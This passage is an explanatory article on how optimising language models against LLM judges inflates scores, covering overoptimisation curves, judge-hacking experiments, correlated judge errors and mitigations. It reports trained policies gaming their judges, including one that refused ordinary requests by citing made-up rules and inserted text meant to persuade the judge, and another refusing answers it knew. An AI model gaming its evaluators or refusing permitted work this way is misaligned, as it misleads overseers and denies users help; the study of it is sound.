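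### Where the pressure comes from

The most direct way to optimise a model against its judge is to use the judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning (RL). In GRPO, a common RL method, the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the update makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains small models this way, with eight answers per prompt and another model grading them against a rubric. If the judge overrates a wrong answer, the update reinforces it as it would a right one. The model then writes more answers like it, the judge overrates those too, and the error can compound over hundreds of steps.

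A judge can also label the preference pairs for DPO. Each mislabelled pair trains the policy towards the worse answer. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent mistake, such as a preference for confident wording, pushes the policy in the same direction every time, so the policy learns it as if it were part of the task.

Best-of-n sampling needs no training. The model writes n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest judge score. Data filtering uses the same selection to build a training set. Researchers fine-tune the model on the examples the judge scores highest, so the model learns the judge's mistakes.

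Readers are least likely to notice optimisation against the judge when researchers choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) or a setting by judge score. If they save a dozen checkpoints and report the one with the best win rate, they have optimised against the evaluation judge too, even if the paper describes it purely as an evaluator.

Prompts can also be optimised against a judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic search revised the instructions given to a defect-finding model. One revision raised the share of the model's explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at finding defects did not change.

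### Why the chosen answers carry more error

The judge's score for an answer is S = Q + E, where Q is the answer's quality by the reference standard and E is the judge's error. Even if E averages zero over all the answers a model might give, it will not average zero over the highest-scoring ones, because an answer can score high through either high quality or a large positive error.

Reporting the best of 16 noisy settings inflates a result for the same reason. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this applies to decisions in general, even when every estimate is unbiased.

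When quality does vary, part of the gain from selection is real. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score brings, on average,

Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

points of quality. Take an invented case in which both variances are 1, so that half of every gain is error. The best of 10 answers then scores about 2.2 points above average, of which 1.1 are real. The best of 100 scores about 3.5 points above average, and 1.8 are real. More selection improves the answers and also increases the average judge error on them.

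This is enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival method improves quality by 1.5 points without using the judge, so the judge's average error on its answers stays at zero. The judge's scores show a gain of 1.5 for the rival and 2.2 for best-of-10, whose true gain is 1.1. The judge was unbiased on ordinary answers, and the difference in error between the two arms came entirely from optimising one of them against the judge.

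When a checkpoint is chosen by its judge score, part of the error in that score comes from luck with the particular test prompts. Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes this part, but not the part that comes from the judge's consistent preferences, because a checkpoint that scored highest by sounding confident will sound confident on the new prompts too.

### The overoptimisation curve

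In the simple case above, more optimisation always brings at least some real improvement. With real reward models, it can eventually reduce quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that as optimisation increased, quality first rose and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising.

Human labels would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a smaller reward model and scored the results with the large one.

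To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is approximately

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. (Strictly, as Wahi notes, this is an upper bound.) With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and reward measured relative to the starting policy, these formulas fitted the reference reward:

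- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the gain shrinks with distance. Each optimisation method has its own fitted values. The RL formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

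Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the location of the peak, as the maximum score.) For RL, the derivative is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the reward is βe^(α/β − 1).

An invented best-of-n case with α = 1 and β = 0.25 shows the rise and fall:

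| Distance d | Approximate n | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 7 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

Choosing among 22,000 answers gives no better result than choosing among six or seven. But the judge score is higher at d = 3 than at d = 2, because adding candidates to best-of-n can only raise the top score. Someone who saw only the judge's scores could not tell that quality had already peaked.

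One prompt in the experiments was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the small reward model picked "A sponge". With n = 100, it picked a confused answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The large reward model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. With n = 30,000, the small model picked a pothole, which the large model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. The large model was the reference standard in this study, but it was also a judge and made mistakes.

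Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of the curve mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Larger reward models had smaller β in both best-of-n and RL, so they were less prone to this decline.

### How two methods can swap places

Suppose two methods both follow the invented curve above. The baseline stops at d = 2 and the new method at d = 3. The judge ranks the new method first, but the new method's reference reward is a quarter lower than the baseline's. The paper would report an improvement, although the new method only moved further along the same curve.

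Stopping too early can also hide a better method. Suppose a second method has the same α and a β of 0.2. At d = 2 it reaches 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the first method. If its training stops at d = 1, it reaches only 0.8 and looks worse than the first method at d = 2. A results table with one checkpoint per method therefore compares stopping points as well as methods.

Matching the KL divergence is a reasonable remedy when both arms use the same algorithm, but it works poorly across algorithms. Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, since a policy can change in ways that affect neither the judge score nor the reference reward. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted reference reward against judge score, although RL reached a higher peak reference reward.

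DPO shows a similar rise and fall even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and win rates rose and then fell as the penalty weakened. With weak penalties, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the data. IPO was less prone to decline, and its largest model showed little or none.

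Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d was about as good. GPT-4 was the reference standard, so its own preferences may have shaped the curves. Still, the result is a reason to read DPO papers cautiously. If plain DPO has passed its peak by the end of training, a new method can beat it just by drifting more slowly from its starting model. Testing both methods at several penalty strengths and checkpoints would show whether the advantage remains.

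### What the 2026 revision changes

The 2022 formulas leave out how the location of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add this. In a simplified model with normally distributed answer quality, they prove that the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the allowed KL divergence (the square of d), M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The first term in the brackets limits how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance. The second limits how much it can gain from the information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further cannot raise the limit.

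The right stopping distance therefore depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in step with log M. If two arms use reward models trained on very different amounts of data, stopping both at the same distance may leave one short of its peak and take the other past it. The formula also implies slow returns from more data, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labelling work by 500 but raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

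Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference standard and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as training judges. They used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers, and a mathematical stand-in for RL that reweights sampled answers. The peak reward closely followed √log M across the range of data tested. For the smallest judge, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to distinguish them clearly. For the two larger judges, √log M predicted the peak significantly better.

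The revision gives the best gain a policy can achieve but does not describe how far quality falls if optimisation continues, so it does not replace the 2022 curve. Aouad and colleagues also used the reference standard to find each peak, which a researcher relying only on the training judge cannot do. They trained no policies and used no human labels.

### Quality does not always fall

Whether quality falls depends on the judge's rarest and largest errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-n when quality has an upper limit and the judge's errors are independent of quality. If the errors are normally distributed, adding candidates keeps improving the chosen answer. If they follow a Laplace distribution, where extreme errors are more common, the improvement levels off. If very large errors are more common still, the highest scores become almost unrelated to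 quality as candidates are added, and the chosen answer is no better on average than a random one. If the errors instead vary most on bad answers, best-of-n can do worse than random choice, even when the judge ranks most answers well.

Tests on real answers are fairly reassuring. Four reward models each scored 256 answers to each problem in two sets of maths problems. When the reward models could see the question as well as the answer, no accuracy curve showed a statistically clear fall. In a larger collection covering five tasks and several reward models, failures were rare and all involved writing code.

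However, these tests covered a limited range of distances. By the formula above, 256 answers correspond to a distance of about 2.1, and the 32 answers per prompt in the larger collection to about 1.6. Gao and colleagues tested distances up to about 3.2. Best-of-n also chooses only among answers the starting model already gives, while training can make very unlikely answers common. Results from best-of-16 with a good reward model are therefore safer to trust than results from hundreds of steps of RL against the same reward model.

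### When acceptance rises and accuracy does not

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested RL on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose exact answers provide a reference standard. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each trained first on 2,000 worked solutions, then with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps against a judge that stayed fixed throughout. The judge received the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The reward was higher the more strongly the judge favoured "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

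Wang tried 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each, and tested accuracy on 200 problems outside the training set. The 0.5-billion policy gave these results against seven judges:

| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 (0.33 at start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 |
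| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 |

AUC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With the Qwen2.5 3B judge, acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The two runs in the table with perfect acceptance had the worst accuracy. Acceptance rates are not directly comparable across rows because each row uses its own judge. Still, a team that picked the run with the highest training reward could easily have picked one of those two.

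Averaged over repeated runs, none of the 12 combinations gained more than 0.04 in accuracy at any point in training. Some single runs gained more, up to 0.085. With only 200 problems, small gains can't be ruled out.

The accepted mistakes looked ordinary. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy added these to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution. Among 220 accepted answers that did not match the reference, the first error was most often a wrong plan (127 cases), followed by an arithmetic slip (54). In most combinations the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so adjusting for length would not have exposed the problem.

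Accuracy on the training problems did rise in 11 of the 12 combinations, which could have misled anyone watching the training curves. The policy samples its answers at random during training, but in the main test it always takes the most likely next word. Wang checked four of the rising combinations and found that training had mostly made the random samples more like the answers the policy already gave with the test's method. Accuracy with that method had hardly changed.

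### What rewarding correct answers can isolate

Flat accuracy does not prove that the judge was at fault, because the policies might have been too small to learn more or the training too short. Wang therefore repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and tested the resulting policies on 500 problems.

With correct rewards, the 1.5-billion policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The same data, algorithm and number of steps could produce learning, so the change of reward is the best explanation for the earlier failure to learn. The 0.5-billion policy gained 0.022, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.059. Since even correct rewards produced no detectable improvement in this policy, the judge does not explain its failure to improve. The judge can still partly explain the policy's losses, because it ended at 0.32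 with correct rewards in the main 200-problem test, compared with 0.02 and 0.09 under the two weakest judges.

The control removes the judge's mistakes, but it also changes the form of the reward, because a correct-answer reward is all or nothing and the judge's is a graded number. That difference may itself affect learning. The judge can accept wrong answers, reject right ones and give noisy scores, and the control cannot show how much each fault contributed. An artificial reward with a chosen rate of each error would help separate them. The control had only two runs per policy and one learning rate, and it requires tasks with exact answers, which most claims about helpful chatbots do not involve.

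A second study found much the same with preference pairs. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen3 model judge its own GSM8K answers and trained it with DPO on the resulting pairs. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When exact answers labelled the pairs instead, accuracy rose by about 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow. (The errors learned from the judge also fooled other judges to some extent.)

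Zhou deliberately lowered accuracy by making the model answer with little reasoning, which affects how far the result applies. A judge's pass rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy can be at most 1 minus the accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy started at 0.84 and the gap after training was only 0.09.

### Better judges limit the damage

Wang measured the depth of exploitation by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted late in training, rescaled so that 0 means a share no higher than at the start and 1 means every wrong answer. Depth was lower for judges with a higher initial AUC, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 combinations (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, depth was also lower for the larger judge.

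A likely reason is that GRPO rewards answers relative to others in the same group. A good judge usually scores a correct answer above the wrong ones. A weak judge scores many wrong answers just as highly, so the policy can raise its reward by making errors that the judge already tends to accept. Even the best judge, Qwen2.5 7B, mainly prevented a loss of accuracy, and both policies finished as accurate as they started.

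Another possibility is that the gap in ability between judge and policy matters more than the judge's own quality. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this. In both, the judge with the larger advantage over its policy was fooled sooner, and in the first it was fooled 3.5 times as fast. Twelve combinations were too few to formally separate the two explanations. Almost all the judges were at least as large as the policy, so the study provides little evidence about weak judges supervising stronger models.

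A judge's size alone is a poor guide to whether it will hold up under optimisation. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Judges that reason before scoring may do better. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against reasoning judges also improved according to a stronger judge, while policies trained against ordinary judges severely exploited them. Wang claims the link between AUC and depth only for general models used as judges without further training, because other researchers have found that more accurate, specially trained maths checkers can still fail under RL.

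## Whether a second judge is independent evidence

Researchers who train against one judge often evaluate with another to guard against judge exploitation. This works if the two judges' errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. Suppose a policy has learned to make arithmetic mistakes that the training judge misses. If the evaluation judge catches them, they won't raise the policy's reported score, but if it misses them too, the reported score will show an improvement that isn't real.

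If two judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both accept the same wrong answer only 4% of the time. If they err on exactly the same answers, the rate is 20%, and the second verdict adds no information.

In a study that compares two arms, two judges can make mistakes on different answers and still both be more lenient towards the new method, perhaps because its answers are longer. ΔFPR, the extra leniency towards the new arm, is then positive for both, and adding more judges with the same bias only makes a wrong result look more certain. Using a judge from a different company does not rule this out, as the uneven results on preference leakage suggested.

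### How often current judges err together

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 items, and the reference standard was the majority label of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent judges:

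n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. At ρ = 0.39 they count as 2.2, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. By the same measure, human annotators counted as 5.8 independent annotators on these items.

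The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Some items are hard for every judge, but this explained only 7% of the gap in the main analysis. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

Newer and more accurate judges may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Two judges with that correlation provide as much as 1.3, so the second adds about a quarter of the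 evidence an independent judge would.

Choosing a second judge from another company did not help in this test, since errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and at 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was 0.07, but the small judges were right only about two times in three, so an independent check on a strong judge may have to be much less accurate. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

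The effective number of votes measures how much information the votes contain, not how often the majority is right, so a panel can be useful even when this number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations amounted to only 2.6 effective votes but together outperformed every individual judge. But in Kohli's study, the best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. Kohli attributes this to weaker judges repeating one another's mistakes and outvoting the best one.

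Authors who use several judges can also overstate their certainty by counting each vote as a separate observation. Treating each prompt as one observation, however many judges scored it, avoids this problem. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs and tested each sample both ways. On one category of prompts, 28% of the samples gave a significant difference only when every vote counted separately, compared with at most 2% on maths prompts.

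### A policy that exploited a judge outside its training

These correlations were measured on ordinary answers. Training can make the problem worse, because a policy may find answers that both judges overrate. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, gives a striking example.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, as their reference standard. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these scored examples. They trained some judges to output a score directly and others to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning first. They then trained policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps against each judge, and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

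The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 held-out answers. On this scale 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Similar decline |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, never shown gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar decline |
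| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, did not predict whether policies trained against it would score well with gpt-oss-120b. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, yet its policies scored well, while policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement scored poorly. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges received almost perfect scores from those judges as their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger non-reasoning judge only delayed the decline.

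The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had largely stopped doing what users asked, even though these scores suggested that reasoning judges had solved the problem. It refused ordinary requests by citing rules that did not exist, and added text designed to convince a judge that refusing was correct. The researchers read more than 100 answers, and all of them followed this pattern. The judge's instructions already warned against such tricks, and several attempts to strengthen those instructions failed.

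Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested this policy on Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the opponent. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), and 39.1% on hard prompts. A second policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its answers also contained text aimed at the judge.

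The policy that earned the creative writing score was refusing to write. A paper reporting only these scores would still have looked careful, because the evaluation judge came from a different company than the training judge, the prompts were different, and the judge compared answers instead of grading them one at a time.

Some details make the result less general. The training judges had been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b, so a policy that exploited them could be expected to exploit gpt-oss-120b too. GPT-4.1 was not used in training, but it is also an OpenAI model. The main comparison omits Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, whose scores would have been a better test of independence. The policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

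### Wrong answers that other judges accept

Zhou found the same problem with wrong answers that contain no obvious tricks. After training on its own verdicts, the Qwen3 model passed more of its maths answers but got no more of them right. Zhou then had other judges grade the same answers. The last column below is calculated from the judges' error rates and the policy's accuracy, using the formula for p given earlier.

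| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | All answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (training judge) | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama, all three must accept | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.57 |

(These figures come from one of three training runs, which is why the training judge's final rate is 0.92 and not the 0.94 given earlier, an average over all three.)

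Scores from every judge in the table rose, although accuracy did not. The apparent gain was about 20 points with the training judge but only 5 with Llama, so an outside judge can expose part of a false gain. But any gain that remains with the outside judge may also be false.

Even when judges from three model families all had to agree, the panel passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run and an average of 65% over the three runs. When Zhou also used the panel as the training judge, accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

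When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, only three of five runs showed a false gain.

### Zhou's argument against pooling judges

Zhou argues that combining such judges cannot restore reliability, whatever the voting rule. The argument has four premises:

1. Judges without a reference answer all respond to one shared property, how plausible an answer looks.
2. The more plausible a wrong answer looks, the more likely each judge is to accept it, or at least it never becomes less likely.
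3. Among equally plausible answers, the judges' verdicts are independent.
4. An extra vote to accept never makes the panel reject. This is true of both majority voting and unanimity.

It follows that a panel requiring unanimity to accept an answer accepts at least as many wrong answers as it would if its members' errors were fully independent. More plausible wrong answers are also at least as likely to get past the panel as less plausible ones, and almost certain to if every member is almost certain to accept them. Training that makes mistakes more plausible can therefore get them past any such panel.

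In an invented case with three judges, half of the wrong answers look plausible. Each judge accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others, or 50% overall. If the judges' errors were fully independent, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers. But their errors are independent only within each half, so all three accept 72.9% of the plausible answers and 0.1% of the others, which averages 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, that average rises to 72.9%.

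The mathematics is sound, but pooling still helps in the example, where requiring unanimity cuts the error rate from 50% to 36.5%. Training also cannot get plausible mistakes past a panel that requires unanimity if one judge reliably recognises them, because that judge will keep voting to reject. The argument therefore depends on its first premise, that no judge on the panel responds to anything better than plausibility.

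Zhou's measurements only partly support this premise. After training, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers (55%), while fully independent judges with the same error rates would have all accepted about 497 (47%). The judges do share errors, but the panel fails mostly because its individual judges are lenient. Shared errors mattered more in a separate test on programming problems, where three judges all accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate for independent judges.

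Some mistakes may be harder for any judge to find, so correlated errors do not prove that plausibility is the cause. Training against the panel gives better evidence, because it also made an outside judge more lenient, but that judge, Qwen3 14B, belongs to the same family as one of the panel's members. The correlation between frontier and small judges is only 0.07, which makes it unlikely that a single property causes all judges' errors. More likely, judges of similar ability share many weaknesses, in which case a panel can still help if one member is different enough and good enough.

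### Judges that answer first

Zhou found a way to make a judge much harder to fool. Qwen3 4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to solve each problem itself before grading. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer first and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. Under this rule, Qwen3 4B accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. A Llama judge under the same rule accepted 3.5%.

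A judge that solves a problem without seeing the policy's answer can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The judge that saw the policy's answer and was merely told to solve the problem accepted ten times as many wrong answers, so the policy's answer must have influenced it.

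The method also prevented a false gain in training, though accuracy stayed flat. Zhou used a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and its false-positive rate stayed at zero over three runs.

The conditions were favourable because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, which had to answer with little reasoning, solved about 20%. On programming problems, Zhou picked the judge's favourite of 16 candidate programs. Answering first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate of the pass rate from 38 to 23 points, but it increased the overestimate from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of the problems wrong itself. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it cannot yet check essays or advice.

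### Which errors a policy inherits

A second judge only has to catch the errors that training carries over to new prompts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied which errors carry over in 814 RL runs. The 7 to 8 billion parameter policies either answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0.5, and a rejected answer earned 0.

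Judges' mistakes about single answers mostly did not carry over from the training questions to new ones. A judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy trained against it more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions and 3 points on new questions. Testing on new questions therefore removes most of this kind of error, even without a second judge.

The judge's mistakes about a whole kind of question did carry over to the policy. At a strict setting, a Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions outside the training set, the Llama policy trained on its verdicts then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had named correctly before training. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", the policy got 94% of the refused questions right, so training had not removed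 the knowledge.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections at a more lenient setting and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The policy refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

Using a panel of judges did not fix this. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges was better overall than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12, and the two policies trained on it refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals. If the evaluation judge would also have marked many of the original answers wrong, it may score these refusals as an improvement. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss,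 but a breakdown by kind of question would.

The worst losses came from judges set to accept only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At the judges' default settings, the policies still answered at least 88% of these capitals. Training with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge, produced no such blind spot, so it would have made a good second judge in this case. The study covers only short factual answers, so it doesn't show whether similar doubts spread in longer writing.

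### When an outside judge confirms the result

Outside judges sometimes support a paper's main conclusion. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical questions, using rewards from different judges. Their method, RaRE, combines two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, giving more weight to the more confident judge and ignoring answers on which the two strongly disagree.

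GPT-4o-mini also graded the final results, on 3,931 English prompts from the medical benchmark HealthBench. To check whether this had affected the comparison, the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade the same answers.

| Training judge or judges | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaRE (GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1) | 36.35 | 35.45 | −0.90 |
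| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.68 | 32.18 | −2.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |

RaRE came first whether GPT-4o-mini or GLM graded the results, and 18 of the 21 pairs of arms kept their order. This is good evidence that RaRE's lead does not come only from GPT-4o-mini's preferences. But the order of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek as training judges reversed. Training with GPT-4o-mini scored 33.89 against 33.81 for DeepSeek when GPT-4o-mini graded, and 30.80 against 33.15 when GLM graded. The first gap is effectively a tie, since each score had a margin of about one point either way. The second gap is harder to explain as noise.

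The two policies trained against a single GPT judge scored 3.1 and 5.1 points lower with GLM as the grader than with GPT-4o-mini, while the other three single-judge policies scored 0.7 to 2.0 points lower. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have favoured policies trained against GPT judges by a few points. But GLM may have biases of its own, so its scores are not a reference standard. Several of the training judges also led to much longer answers, which both evaluation judges may reward.

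GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers, could have provided stronger evidence, but RaRE's score of 41.2% was not significantly different from the best single-judge policy's 40.6%.

The study also shows one way two judges can work better than one. Averaging the scores of Gemini and DeepSeek gave a policy that scored 30.7, between the scores of the policies trained on each judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised this to 34.7. Zhou's argument does not cover this rule, because a higher score from one judge can create a disagreement and cancel the answer's reward. The rule does not correct mistakes that both judges accept.

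The other reassuring case involves prompts instead of training. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used an automatic search to rewrite the instructions of a research agent built on GPT-5.4. The agent's score, which depended on correct answers and well-supported citations, rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about new topics. The judges behind that score were also GPT models, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade 12 of the tasks. On those 12, the gain was 0.129 with Claude and 0.069 with the GPT judges.

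Twelve tasks are too few to establish much. The change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across the full 500 tasks. If Claude's scores varied as much, an average over 12 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.09, so a gain of 0.129 could easily be noise. The content of the new instructions is stronger evidence of a real improvement. They told the agent to attach one claim to each citation and to check that the cited page supported it, which should improve a research report by anyone's standard.

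Outside judges may have been more helpful in these two studies because the studies involved less optimisation. Lumer and colleagues ran their agent 240 times during the search, and each RaRE training run used 6,400 answers. The Llama policy that learned to refuse, by contrast, had produced more than a million answers, and its score began to climb steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. But in Zhou's main experiment, errors that fooled judges from other model families appeared after training on only about 1,000 sampled answers, on a task where the policy was usually wrong to begin with.

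### Whether only people stay outside the loop

Laura Dietz, who studies search systems, takes a stricter position in the University of New Hampshire paper *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*. Dietz accepts that using a judge inside a system can bring improvements that hold up when people assess the results, but objects to then trusting the same kind of judge to evaluate that system.

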